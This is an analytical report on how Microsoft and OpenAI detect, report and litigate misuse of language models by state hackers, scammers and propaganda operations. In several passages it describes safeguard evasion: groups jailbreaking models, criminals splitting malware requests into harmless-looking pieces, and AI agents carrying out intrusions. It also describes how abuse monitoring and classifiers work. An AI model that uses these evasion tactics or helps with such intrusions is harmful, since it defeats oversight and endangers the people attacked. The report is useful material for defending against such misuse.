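# How Microsoft and OpenAI Report and Act on AI Misuse: Threat Intelligence, Annual Reports and Lawsuits

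## Who investigates AI misuse at Microsoft and OpenAI, and how

Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, investigate people who use generative AI for hacking, fraud and propaganda, and publish part of what they find. Much of what the public knows about such misuse comes from them. Most of the systems involved are large language models (LLMs), which produce text or computer code in answer to written requests. OpenAI builds these models and sells access to them, and Microsoft sells them to business customers through a cloud service called the Azure OpenAI Service, so both companies are reporting on abuse of their own products. They are also not independent of each other. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups*, a news report on their first joint findings in February 2024, notes that Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

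Microsoft and OpenAI publish their evidence in case reports on particular groups, yearly statistics in the Microsoft Digital Defense Report, and Microsoft's court filings. Three teams produce most of the case reports and lawsuits, and how far to trust a finding depends a good deal on what the team behind it could see.

### The three teams

Microsoft Threat Intelligence is a team of analysts who follow hacking groups over years. In a post of 14 February 2024, Microsoft said it tracked more than 300 "threat actors", the industry's term for whoever is behind an attack, including 160 state-linked groups and 50 ransomware gangs. A state-linked group is one that analysts attribute to a government or to people working for one. The analysts use data that Microsoft receives as a maker of operating systems, email and cloud services. This data covers the servers and web addresses that attackers use,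 their phishing emails and the malware on customers' devices. The analysts can publish their findings, warn the targets and improve Microsoft's security products. OpenAI holds the records of what people type into ChatGPT.

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), formed in 2008, is a team of lawyers and investigators who use the analysts' findings to take legal action. It can sue, ask a judge to take web addresses away from an attacker, demand records from other companies through the court, and refer suspects to the police. Microsoft says on its page about the unit that the DCU's work with law enforcement has led to more than 780 arrests. The DCU can also act without a judge by sending copyright notices to companies that host malware, as film studios do with pirated movies. It can do this because malware very often contains Microsoft's copyrighted programming interfaces, according to Richard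 Boscovich, the former prosecutor who leads the unit's litigation, in an interview for Microsoft.

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI's half of the February announcement, lists the company's Intelligence and Investigations, Safety, Security and Integrity teams. The best-known investigator is Ben Nimmo, whom the television station WPTV identified as principal investigator on the Intelligence and Investigations team. OpenAI's investigators can examine an account's prompts, the files its user uploaded and the model's answers, and compare these with posts on public websites. When they find abuse, they can disable the account, end the service or limit access to it without going to court.

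Investigators who can read users' prompts still have to infer some facts and cannot verify others. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), users drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, the mainland standard, whereas Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. The investigators inferred that the operators were on the mainland, which is reasonable but not certain. For a romance scam in the same report, the main evidence of its scale was what the scammers themselves had typed, and OpenAI wrote that it could not verify the figures.

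Investigators cannot always identify who is behind a campaign. For *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI's investigators matched text and images from banned accounts to posts on X, but they could not establish which institution the operators of one of the two campaigns worked for. OpenAI was itself a target of that campaign, which it linked to accounts spreading false claims of a ChatGPT data leak.

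### What the group names mean

In April 2023, Microsoft began giving hacking groups two-word names in which the second word is a type of weather that stands for the group's origin or motive (Microsoft, 2023). Blizzard means Russia, Typhoon China, Sandstorm Iran and Sleet North Korea, while Tempest means the group is after money. The first word distinguishes groups that share a weather name but differ in their targets, infrastructure or "TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures, or how an attacker works). Other firms have their own names for the same groups. For example, Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence, is also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, and Microsoft called it Strontium before 2023.

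When Microsoft's analysts see a cluster of activity and do not yet know who is behind it, they label it "Storm" with a four-digit number. Before giving it a full name, they want to know its infrastructure, tools, victims and motivation, and to have "high confidence" about its origin or identity. Some clusters keep the Storm label indefinitely. A name ending in "Typhoon" therefore records a conclusion Microsoft reached by its own standard, but not the evidence for it.

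### From a known server to a closed account

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that five state-linked groups had been using OpenAI's services: two Chinese, one Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean. Together, the companies' two posts describe the procedure fairly clearly.

The investigation started at Microsoft, whose analysts already knew some of the servers and digital identities that each group used and kept checking them for changes. They collected activity on this infrastructure and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for matching use of its own platform and then examined what the account holders had been asking for. OpenAI says such work includes using its own models to pursue leads and assess an adversary's intentions. OpenAI then terminated the accounts, and both companies published on the same day.

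The order matters because most of the requests were ordinary ones for translations, public information or help with coding errors. A filter that looks for dangerous content would probably have let most of them through. They were significant because of who was making them, which Microsoft could help OpenAI establish.

The same order limited the exercise to groups that Microsoft already tracked, on machines it already knew. A group that opened an account from an unknown machine could well have gone undetected. Microsoft called the five a sample of the activity it had observed, so they are not a count of all the state hackers using ChatGPT.

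Neither company disclosed how many accounts were involved or which technical traces OpenAI used to match them. Microsoft's post describes several of the groups' requests in more detail than OpenAI's does, and presents some of them as Microsoft's own observations. It is unclear from the posts whether OpenAI sent material back to Microsoft or Microsoft's analysts saw some of it on the attackers' side.

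OpenAI continues to close accounts and publish its reasons. In October, Antoniuk (2026) reported on a recent round of closures concerning propaganda campaigns, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

### Microsoft's four principles

Along with the findings, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with state hackers, organised manipulators of public opinion and the criminal syndicates it tracks. First, when it detects an identified group using its AI services, it will act against the group, for instance by disabling accounts or cutting off access. Second, if it sees a group using another provider's AI, it will promptly tell that provider and share the relevant data, so that the provider can verify the finding and act under its own policies. Third, it will regularly exchange information with others about how such groups use AI. Fourth, it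 will be transparent about the abuse it detects in its own systems and the measures it takes.

The second principle is the most concrete, and it roughly describes what Microsoft had just done with OpenAI. The others give Microsoft wide discretion. It will take "appropriate" action and inform the public "as appropriate", with no deadlines and no outside check. They also apply to groups that Microsoft has identified, so their reach depends on the tracking and naming described above. OpenAI published a similar list that day. It too promised to disrupt misuse, exchange information and publish findings "when warranted", and it added that it would use what it learned from abusers to improve its safeguards. It made no separate promise to alert competitors.

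### A Digital Crimes Unit case in outline

Closing an account doesn't shut down the attacker's own servers and websites, which other companies usually host. In the United States, those companies won't act against them without a court order. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023) explain how Microsoft gets one in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*. Hogan-Burney manages the Microsoft department that includes the DCU, and Ramsey is a lawyer in private practice who litigates cybercrime cases.

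The investigators first map the domain names and internet addresses the attackers use. Microsoft then sues, often naming the defendants as "John Does", the American placeholder for people whose names the plaintiff does not know. It has to fit hacking into existing law. In one case, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020), Microsoft relied on the federal computer fraud statute, trademark law and trespass to chattels, an old common-law claim for interfering with someone's belongings.

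At this stage the complaint is under seal, and the judge hears only from Microsoft. Boscovich's reason is that attackers who got notice would move everything off the domain. If the evidence satisfies the judge, the court issues a temporary restraining order. The order directs the companies that administer web addresses to disable the attackers' domains or hand them to Microsoft, which is called a domain seizure. Microsoft posts a bond, typically between $50,000 and $250,000, in case the order causes damage.

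After the seizure, the court unseals the papers and Microsoft notifies the defendants, mostly through the email and messaging addresses they have used. Microsoft also tries to identify the defendants through discovery, which lets a party compel others to hand over records. If it succeeds, it can amend the complaint to name them. Meanwhile, a preliminary injunction keeps the restrictions in place. When no defendant answers, Microsoft asks for a default judgment and a permanent injunction.

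The early steps in a lawsuit go quickly, but naming the defendants takes longer. The docket in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a case about two malware families that shared infrastructure, lists a complaint on 10 June 2026, a restraining order the next day, Microsoft's motion to unseal on 23 June and a preliminary injunction on 7 July. In the suit over Storm-2139, a network that resold illicit access to AI services, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the company sued ten John Does in December 2024 and named four people the following February.

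Some defendants are never identified. In December 2019 Microsoft sued a North Korean group it then called Thallium. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction in April 2021, still against "John Does 1-2". Microsoft now calls the group Emerald Sleet. It is one of the five groups in the February 2024 announcement, where Microsoft described it as highly active throughout 2023. The injunction was never likely to make the hackers stop, but it has practical value because it gives Microsoft control over their domains.

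Microsoft would soon lose that hold if it had to return to the judge for every new domain, so in cases against state-linked groups the DCU asks the court to appoint a monitor to keep watching the case. Boscovich says that when a new domain meets preset criteria, the unit can get a telephone hearing within 24 to 48 hours and take the domain down. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that the litigation against Forest Blizzard began in 2016 and had a monitor until March 2025. So at least two of the five groups had been DCU defendants for years before OpenAI closed their accounts.

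The lawsuits also give Microsoft threat intelligence. Once Microsoft controls a seized domain, it can point the domain at a "sinkhole", a Microsoft server that records which infected computers are still trying to connect to it. The DCU shares those records with internet providers, national response teams and Microsoft customers.

The legal scholars Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti criticized this strategy in 2021, arguing that courts lack the expertise to judge takedown requests, that the bonds are absurdly low, and that Microsoft shows little interest in litigating the merits. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, who are not neutral, answer that Microsoft files sworn declarations, that judges question its witnesses, and that defendants get repeated notice and may appear at any time. They concede that in one early case, *Microsoft v. Al Mutairi*, a faulty technical measure briefly cut off uninvolved users.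 A sworn declaration is stronger evidence than a company blog post because lying in it is a crime. But in a default case nobody cross-examines Microsoft's witnesses for the defendants, so the judgment shows only that Microsoft persuaded a judge who heard one side.

### Whether the companies read people's chats

Six days after the February 2024 announcement, the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024) that the companies could know such things only if they "spy on chatbot sessions". He assumed that the terms of service allowed it. A reader commented that the groups might have been detected by other means before their use of LLMs was discovered.

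The companies' own account of how the search began, with attackers' servers, supports the reader. Neither post implies that anyone had to trawl through ordinary users' conversations. But Schneier is right about the next step. OpenAI could not have reported that Salmon Typhoon asked about ways to hide processes on a system unless a person or a program had gone through what Salmon Typhoon wrote. The 2026 reports are more explicit about this. Investigators found users in Cambodia who had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer".

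OpenAI states in its documentation that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs by default when customers use its models through the API, the interface that lets other software call them. The logs may include prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days unless the law or certain other needs require longer.

Microsoft runs separate monitoring on the Azure OpenAI Service. In its description of the system, Microsoft sets out four stages:

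1. Classifier programs check prompts and answers for harmful content and grade its severity.
2. Other software scores each customer's pattern of use. Frequent or severe hits raise the score, and so do repeated attempts to get round the model's safeguards.
3. The system may then sample the flagged material for review, by default by an AI model. A Microsoft employee may step in when the automated review is not confident enough or not available.
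4. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

According to Microsoft's data-privacy documentation, last revised in October 2025, the company's human reviewers can open only prompts that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval each time. OpenAI does not have access to Azure customers' prompts. Customers with sensitive data can apply to be exempt from storage and human review. Automated review may continue for these customers, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate.

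The rules have changed since Schneier wrote. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Simon (2025), a customer on Microsoft's support forum, quoted a sentence from the September 2024 version of Microsoft's page. It said the service stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, and Simon asked what had happened to it. Microsoft had added AI review to the page in November 2024. The current text refers to samples selected after signs of abuse and sets no time limit on storing prompts for human review.

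## Case reports on state-linked groups using language models

OpenAI dates its public threat reporting from 14 February 2024, when it and Microsoft published the five cases and two reassuring conclusions. Readers can use the companies' later reports to check how well those conclusions have held up.

### What the five groups asked for

Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group, asked about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and specific technical parameters. Microsoft took these questions as an attempt to learn in depth what satellites can do. It cautiously inferred that the technologies "may pertain" to conventional military operations in Ukraine, where the group had been very active against organizations connected with the war. The group also wanted help writing basic scripts for tasks such as handling files and picking out data. Overall, the group appeared to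 Microsoft to be exploring the uses of a new technology.

The North Korean group Emerald Sleet had a more obvious use for language models because its operations depend on writing. It sends spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient, to prominent experts on North Korea. Microsoft had observed it posing as universities and non-governmental organizations to get experts to reply with their views on policy toward the country. The group used the models to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts concerned with defense or North Korea's nuclear weapons program, and to draft text that such a campaign could use.

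Microsoft described the text Emerald Sleet generated as "likely" for use in spear-phishing, and OpenAI wrote that it "could be used" in phishing campaigns. Neither company reported that any of it had reached a target. Emerald Sleet also researched publicly known software flaws, including "Follina", a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool. Its remaining requests were for simple scripts and help with web technologies.

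Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, asked for phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built, and for help with code that security software would miss. Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, researched companies and security tools and asked for scripts, translations and commands that intruders use once inside a system. Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, used the models much like a search engine, to ask about intelligence agencies, prominent people and regional politics. The model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious.

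### The nine categories

Microsoft also proposed a common vocabulary for such cases. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two catalogs that security teams use to label attacks. ATT&CK covers hacking techniques in general, and ATLAS covers threats involving AI systems. Microsoft said it was working with MITRE to add "LLM-themed TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures) to the catalogs, and it listed nine. The table shows which of the five groups Microsoft placed under each of the nine.

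| Category | What it covers | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on technologies and possible weaknesses | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts | All five |
| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, including malware | None |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating and writing messages to manipulate people | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
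| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding software flaws | Emerald Sleet |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating or refining the code that an attack delivers | None |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity look normal | Crimson Sandstorm |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting round protections such as two-factor login | None |
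| LLM-advised resource development | Developing or modifying tools, and planning operations | None |

Microsoft's analysts labeled each request by its purpose. For Emerald Sleet, they filed the search for think tanks and experts under reconnaissance, the draft emails under social engineering, the questions about Follina under vulnerability research, and a request for a script to pick out certain user events on a computer under scripting. The group therefore appears in four rows, although the first two kinds of request probably served the same phishing operation. The labels don't show whether the answers helped, and a system administrator who asked how Follina works would have typed much the same thing.

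Four of the nine categories have no case among the five groups. Microsoft drew the list partly from "other potential misuse of AI", so it includes things attackers might do as well as things these groups did. Microsoft's profiles of the Chinese groups also use two labels that aren't on the list, one for operating commands and one for technical translation.

OpenAI later adopted the scheme loosely. In October 2025 it sorted hacking cases under an "LLM ATT&CK Framework" and linked to Microsoft's post, but some of its headings were not among the scheme's nine categories. The categories are useful for describing a case, but it would be hard to use them to count cases across the two companies' reports.

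### The two conclusions, and how far they reach

Microsoft concluded that neither company had yet observed "particularly novel or unique" AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques resulting from these groups' use of AI. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what people could already do with publicly available non-AI tools.

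OpenAI based its conclusion on earlier red-team assessments, not on the five cases. In those assessments, the company and outside security experts examined what GPT-4 could do for an attacker. OpenAI wrote that the groups' activities were "consistent with" the results. This is weak support, because hackers might ask only easy questions even if the model could do more.

Microsoft based its conclusion on five cases it chose to illustrate the techniques it wanted the industry to track. Cases chosen this way can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how often. Without counts of accounts or prompts, an outsider cannot tell whether Emerald Sleet asked about Follina once or for weeks. The Associated Press story *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (Bajak, 2024) reported that the activity came mainly from Iran and North Korea and less from Russia and China,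 but Microsoft's post gives no figures to check this against.

Microsoft also limited its finding of no significant attacks to "the LLMs we monitor closely". That excludes other companies' models and any model that a group runs on its own computers. A well-funded intelligence service that wanted to hide its activity would have good reason to use one of those.

The critics Bajak quoted objected to the companies' part in the problem, not to the findings. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, asked why the companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Amit Yoran, then head of the security firm Tenable, said it was no surprise that bad actors used language models, since "that decision was made when Pandora's Box was opened". Others had called the public release of ChatGPT and its rivals irresponsibly hasty. Edward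 Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, accepted that there might be no immediately obvious threat but expected such AI to become one of the most powerful weapons of every state's military.

McGraw has a point about the selling, since Microsoft's post promotes its own product, Copilot for Security, as part of the answer. But worried customers help a firm sell defenses and make it harder to sell language models, and both conclusions from February 2024 were reassuring. The companies' interest in reassuring customers is a reason to want the missing numbers, though it doesn't make the conclusions false.

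The companies explained why they published cases they considered minor. Microsoft wanted to expose "early-stage, incremental moves" by well-known groups and tell other defenders how it was blocking them. OpenAI argued that what the most sophisticated attackers try today hints at what may become widespread later, and it conceded that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse. This is a reasonable case for early warning, but it doesn't explain why the companies gave no measure of scale.

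### OpenAI's later reports

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That total includes scams, propaganda and surveillance as well as hacking, so it is not a count of state hacking groups. In the report's hacking cases, OpenAI found no evidence of new tactics or that its models had given anyone novel offensive capabilities, much as it had in 2024.

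The best-documented of those cases concerns Chinese-language accounts used to write phishing emails and work on malware. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. OpenAI matched the accounts to a group that other security firms had already described, and in at least one instance the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The operators wanted polite, idiomatic letters in several languages, and they revised the wording repeatedly but left implausible contact details in the signatures. Although the method was not new, OpenAI concluded that the operators had gained fluency and speed, which matter when writing phishing emails in a foreign language.

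In another case, OpenAI found Korean-language accounts whose activity matched what the security industry knows of North Korean hackers, but it declined to attribute them on its own evidence. A third case involved Russian-speaking criminals. The model refused their direct requests for malware, so they asked for individually harmless pieces of code and, OpenAI believes, assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns of behavior over time. Because a competent attacker can avoid making openly malicious requests, OpenAI's claim that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" is less reassuring than it sounds.

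OpenAI also found more and more operators using several companies' models together. In February 2025, it reported on actors of apparent Chinese origin who used, or tried to use, its models and those of another American laboratory. The phishing group of October 2025 asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A Russian propaganda operation had ChatGPT write a video script and turn it into instructions for another company's video generator. In each of the October cases, OpenAI could see what the operators planned but could not confirm what they did next.

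The most revealing example came in February 2026. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The same person later used ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics described. The other details rest on one official's account of colleagues' work, which may be exaggerated.

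If the account is broadly right, OpenAI saw this large operation only because one participant wanted help with paperwork. It would have seen little of the content, because other models were producing it. In June 2026, OpenAI caught two other networks from China that used ChatGPT to write their posts, including comments blaming AI data centers for Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI said it could not determine why these networks had chosen an American model.

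OpenAI's 2026 reports mainly cover propaganda and scams and describe no network break-ins, so they add little on hacking, but they give some evidence of how much AI helps. OpenAI rates propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far a campaign spreads. It gave the lowest rating to the June networks, which had relied on ChatGPT for comments and cartoons. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute.

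OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America. Much of what the center published was original work by local employees, who, Antoniuk reported, apparently did not know that Russians were behind it. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators appeared to use ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put this operation in Category 5 and had not disrupted one at that level before.

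The campaigns that relied on AI for their content reached few people, while one that used it mainly for office reports spread widely. A few cases can't establish what makes a campaign spread, but these fit what OpenAI had found in February, when some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

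### Coral Sleet and Microsoft's 2026 account

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes AI as a "force multiplier" that saves attackers time and effort, while people still set the objectives, choose the targets and decide whether to attack. Its main examples are North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities, a scheme Microsoft tracks as Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet.

Coral Sleet, previously Storm-1877, used AI in more technically ambitious ways. Microsoft reports that the group used AI coding tools to write, refine and rewrite malware, and generated new malicious code by "jailbreaking" models, or writing prompts that bypass their safeguards. It also used agentic AI, which can plan steps, operate software and adjust to the results without a person prompting each action. The group used these tools to create fake company websites, set up servers, and test and deploy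 its malware.

Microsoft's published evidence supports only part of this description. It showed extracts from OtterCookie, a piece of Coral Sleet malware, that contain green check marks, red crosses and conversational comments like those AI coding assistants often produce. Microsoft called these features "consistent with" AI-assisted creation, which is fair, though human programmers can write that way too. Microsoft said its analysts observed the jailbreaking and the agentic tools, but it published no evidence of either. It also did not name the models involved or measure the "rapid capability growth" it attributed to the group.

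Jasper Sleet used AI for more mundane tasks. Its members asked for lists of plausible names and summaries of job advertisements, and used a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents. Once hired, they used AI to answer colleagues' emails and keep up with the work. OpenAI had described a similar scheme in the June 2025 edition of its threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), in which people who may have been contractors completed job-application tasks with ChatGPT and used it to draft questions about their pay. The two companies drew on different data and may have been watching different groups.

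Other parts of *AI as tradecraft* are less well supported. Microsoft lists many ways attackers use AI after a break-in, from finding valuable files to setting a ransom, but names no group or incident for any of them. Its named example of research into software flaws is still Emerald Sleet's work on Follina, which it first gave two years earlier. Much of the post is advice to use Microsoft's security products.

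### SesameOp and cooperation between the companies

Microsoft and OpenAI worked together again after their February 2024 collaboration. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident-response team found an unusual piece of malware while investigating a break-in at an organization where the intruders had been present for months. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), published that November, explains how the malware worked. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the malware collected them through the Assistants API, an OpenAI interface for building custom assistants. It then ran the commands on the infected machine and posted the encrypted results back to the account.

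Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. The malware contained an API key, the secret code that lets software use a paid service, and OpenAI identified and disabled a key and the associated account. As in 2024, Microsoft brought the case to OpenAI, but this one started from a victim's computer and not from the servers of a group that Microsoft already knew. Microsoft judged that the purpose was espionage but did not attribute the malware to a named group or a government.

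The attackers behind SesameOp used OpenAI's API to disguise their traffic as connections to a reputable service, not for its AI capabilities. OpenAI confirmed in its review that their account had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise used its models or services. Another company's storage service might have worked as well.

OpenAI also exchanges leads with other companies. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said details published by Anthropic, a rival AI developer, had allowed it to link a propaganda operation Anthropic had exposed to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

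### Which of the 2024 conclusions still hold

Microsoft's 2024 description of AI as a productivity tool for attackers has held up best. It fits most of the cases that Microsoft and OpenAI have published since, including Jasper Sleet's job applications and the phishing letters to Taiwan. It fits some groups better than others, and in October 2026 Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* reported that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI to varying degrees.

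Microsoft's statement that it had found nothing "particularly novel or unique" was probably a fair account of what it had seen by early 2024, but it is now out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign with only occasional human direction. This goes well beyond anything Microsoft and OpenAI had reported by then.

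Microsoft's findings have moved the same way. In March 2026 it had seen "early" experiments with agentic AI and no large-scale use. By 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used an agentic hacking framework called ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets, which work like passwords for software. AI agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organizations. People have long searched public code for leaked passwords, but now an agent can do the searching and then carry on with the intrusion. On 1 December, Maniath and Jasmin (2026) reported in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* that AI assistance had sped up break-ins to Linux servers. These posts don't establish that most attackers work this way, but they do show that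 agentic attacks have moved beyond the experiments Microsoft described in March.

OpenAI's 2024 phrase "limited, incremental" is the most outdated, because it was a judgment about GPT-4. In the latest Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) writes that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes" for both attackers and defenders. In October 2025, OpenAI still reported that the hackers it caught had gained no novel capabilities, but that finding covered only those hackers. The tests behind the 2024 conclusion cannot show what a more determined group could do with a newer model.

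## What the Microsoft Digital Defense Reports say about AI

The case reports give almost no numbers, but Microsoft publishes many in its annual Digital Defense Report, which covers every kind of cyberattack. Much of the report is now about AI. The 2025 edition had a five-page section on AI threats, and the 2026 edition has a 22-page chapter on AI right after the introduction.

Each edition covers one Microsoft financial year, from July to June, and comes out in the autumn. The 2025 edition was the sixth, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). The seventh came out on 1 October 2026 and covers July 2025 to June 2026.

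### Where the numbers come from

Many of the numbers come from telemetry, the records that Microsoft's products automatically send back from customers' devices, email, cloud services and sign-in systems. Others come from Microsoft's incident-response team, which investigates break-ins for customers.

Microsoft (2025) counted more than 100 trillion "security signals" a day in its telemetry. A signal is one piece of this data and may have nothing to do with an attack, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* said the total suggested "a dramatic escalation in AI-driven attacks". In 2026, Microsoft reported more than 165 trillion signals a day, but its other daily figures hardly grew, and one fell.

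| Daily figure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security signals | Over 100 trillion | Over 165 trillion | About +65% |
| Emails screened | 5 billion | 5.2 billion | +4% |
| New malware files blocked | 4.5 million | About 4.7 million | +4% |
| Identity risk detections | 38 million | 31 million | −18% |

Signals rose by two-thirds while identity risk detections, which are warnings that someone may have taken over an account, fell by almost a fifth. The signal count therefore probably reflects how much data Microsoft collects more than how many attacks occur.

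Nobody outside Microsoft can check the totals. Microsoft has good reason not to publish the underlying records, which contain customers' data, but it also gives too little detail for anyone to test the percentages it derives from them. For example, its 2025 chart of how intruders got in doesn't give the number of cases.

The records are also not a random sample, because telemetry covers organizations that use Microsoft's products and the incident-response cases cover customers who asked Microsoft for help. The United States suffered 25.5% of the attacks recorded in the 2026 edition, as Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, but that share may partly reflect where Microsoft's customers are.

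The 2025 edition lists among its contributors a team that curates Microsoft's public metrics and "ensures that the messages align with Microsoft's perspectives". Many large companies have such a team, and having one doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the people choosing them aren't neutral.

A more basic weakness of telemetry is that it can't establish for certain whether a person or a language model wrote a message. An email filter, for example, can record the sender, wording and links. Any claim based on telemetry about how much AI contributes to attacks therefore rests on inference, however many trillions of signals Microsoft has. OpenAI, by contrast, can look in its logs for the request to write the message.

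### From experiments to "autonomous malware"

Microsoft said in the 2023 edition that attackers were already using AI to refine phishing messages and make synthetic images for propaganda. A year later, after the five cases with OpenAI, it described criminals and state hackers as experimenting with AI, and said it had not seen AI-generated propaganda sway audiences. The headline numbers of 2024 concerned threats other than AI, mainly attacks on accounts, and more than 99% of those were still password attacks, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*.

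In 2025, Microsoft published a count of AI-generated content from state adversaries. According to the Associated Press, it identified more than 200 samples in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024. Microsoft calls these "assessed" samples, so the count depends partly on how much material its analysts examined and how well they could recognize AI-generated content. Two hundred is a small number, since one operator could generate that many samples in a day. The growth is plausible, but the count doesn't measure how many people saw the content, and OpenAI's cases suggest that much of it reaches almost nobody.

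In the introduction to the 2025 edition, two Microsoft executives wrote that autonomous malware and AI agents could already change their tactics "on the fly". Ten pages later, the report lists the same technology among threats that Microsoft expected to grow over the next year. It says attackers "will" deploy autonomous malware and "could" use agents that rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Neither passage names a case. The forecast was more accurate than the introduction. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said that a human was typically still behind these attacks, "not fully autonomous or agentic AI running campaigns".

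Microsoft reported in the 2025 edition that identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and suggested that this "may reflect" attackers' use of AI to write convincing lures. That explanation also looks weak, because the preceding page shows that more than 97% of identity attacks were password spraying or brute force, which means trying passwords against accounts until one works. Those attacks don't need a lure, so AI-written messages could explain at most a small part of the rise.

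But Microsoft also wrote in the same edition that the daily threats organizations face "largely remain the same" and come from opportunists exploiting known security gaps.

### The 54% click rate

In the 2025 edition's best-known figure about AI, 54% of recipients clicked on AI-generated phishing emails, compared with 12% for conventional ones (SC Media, *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*). Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) describes AI phishing emails as "achieving" the 54% rate, as if it had been measured in real attacks. Microsoft (2026) repeated both percentages in an infographic, with an endnote citing its own incident-response data as the source "unless otherwise stated", so readers could again take the percentages as measurements from real attacks.

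The figure almost certainly comes from an academic experiment reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), by Fred Heiding, Bruce Schneier and colleagues. The two click rates match those in the study exactly. Microsoft also cites the study in the 2025 edition's endnotes, for the related claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

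Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups:

- Arbitrary, untailored phishing emails, which served as the control, had a click rate of 12%.
- Emails that human experts wrote for the recipient had a click rate of 54%.
- Emails that an AI system produced without human help, after researching the recipient, also had a click rate of 54%.
- Emails that AI produced with some human help had a click rate of 56%.

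Microsoft's comparison uses the first and third groups and leaves out the human experts, who did exactly as well as the AI. The big difference in the experiment was between personalized and generic emails. The study did not find that AI writes more persuasive phishing emails than people do, but a reader who sees only 54% and 12% will think it did.

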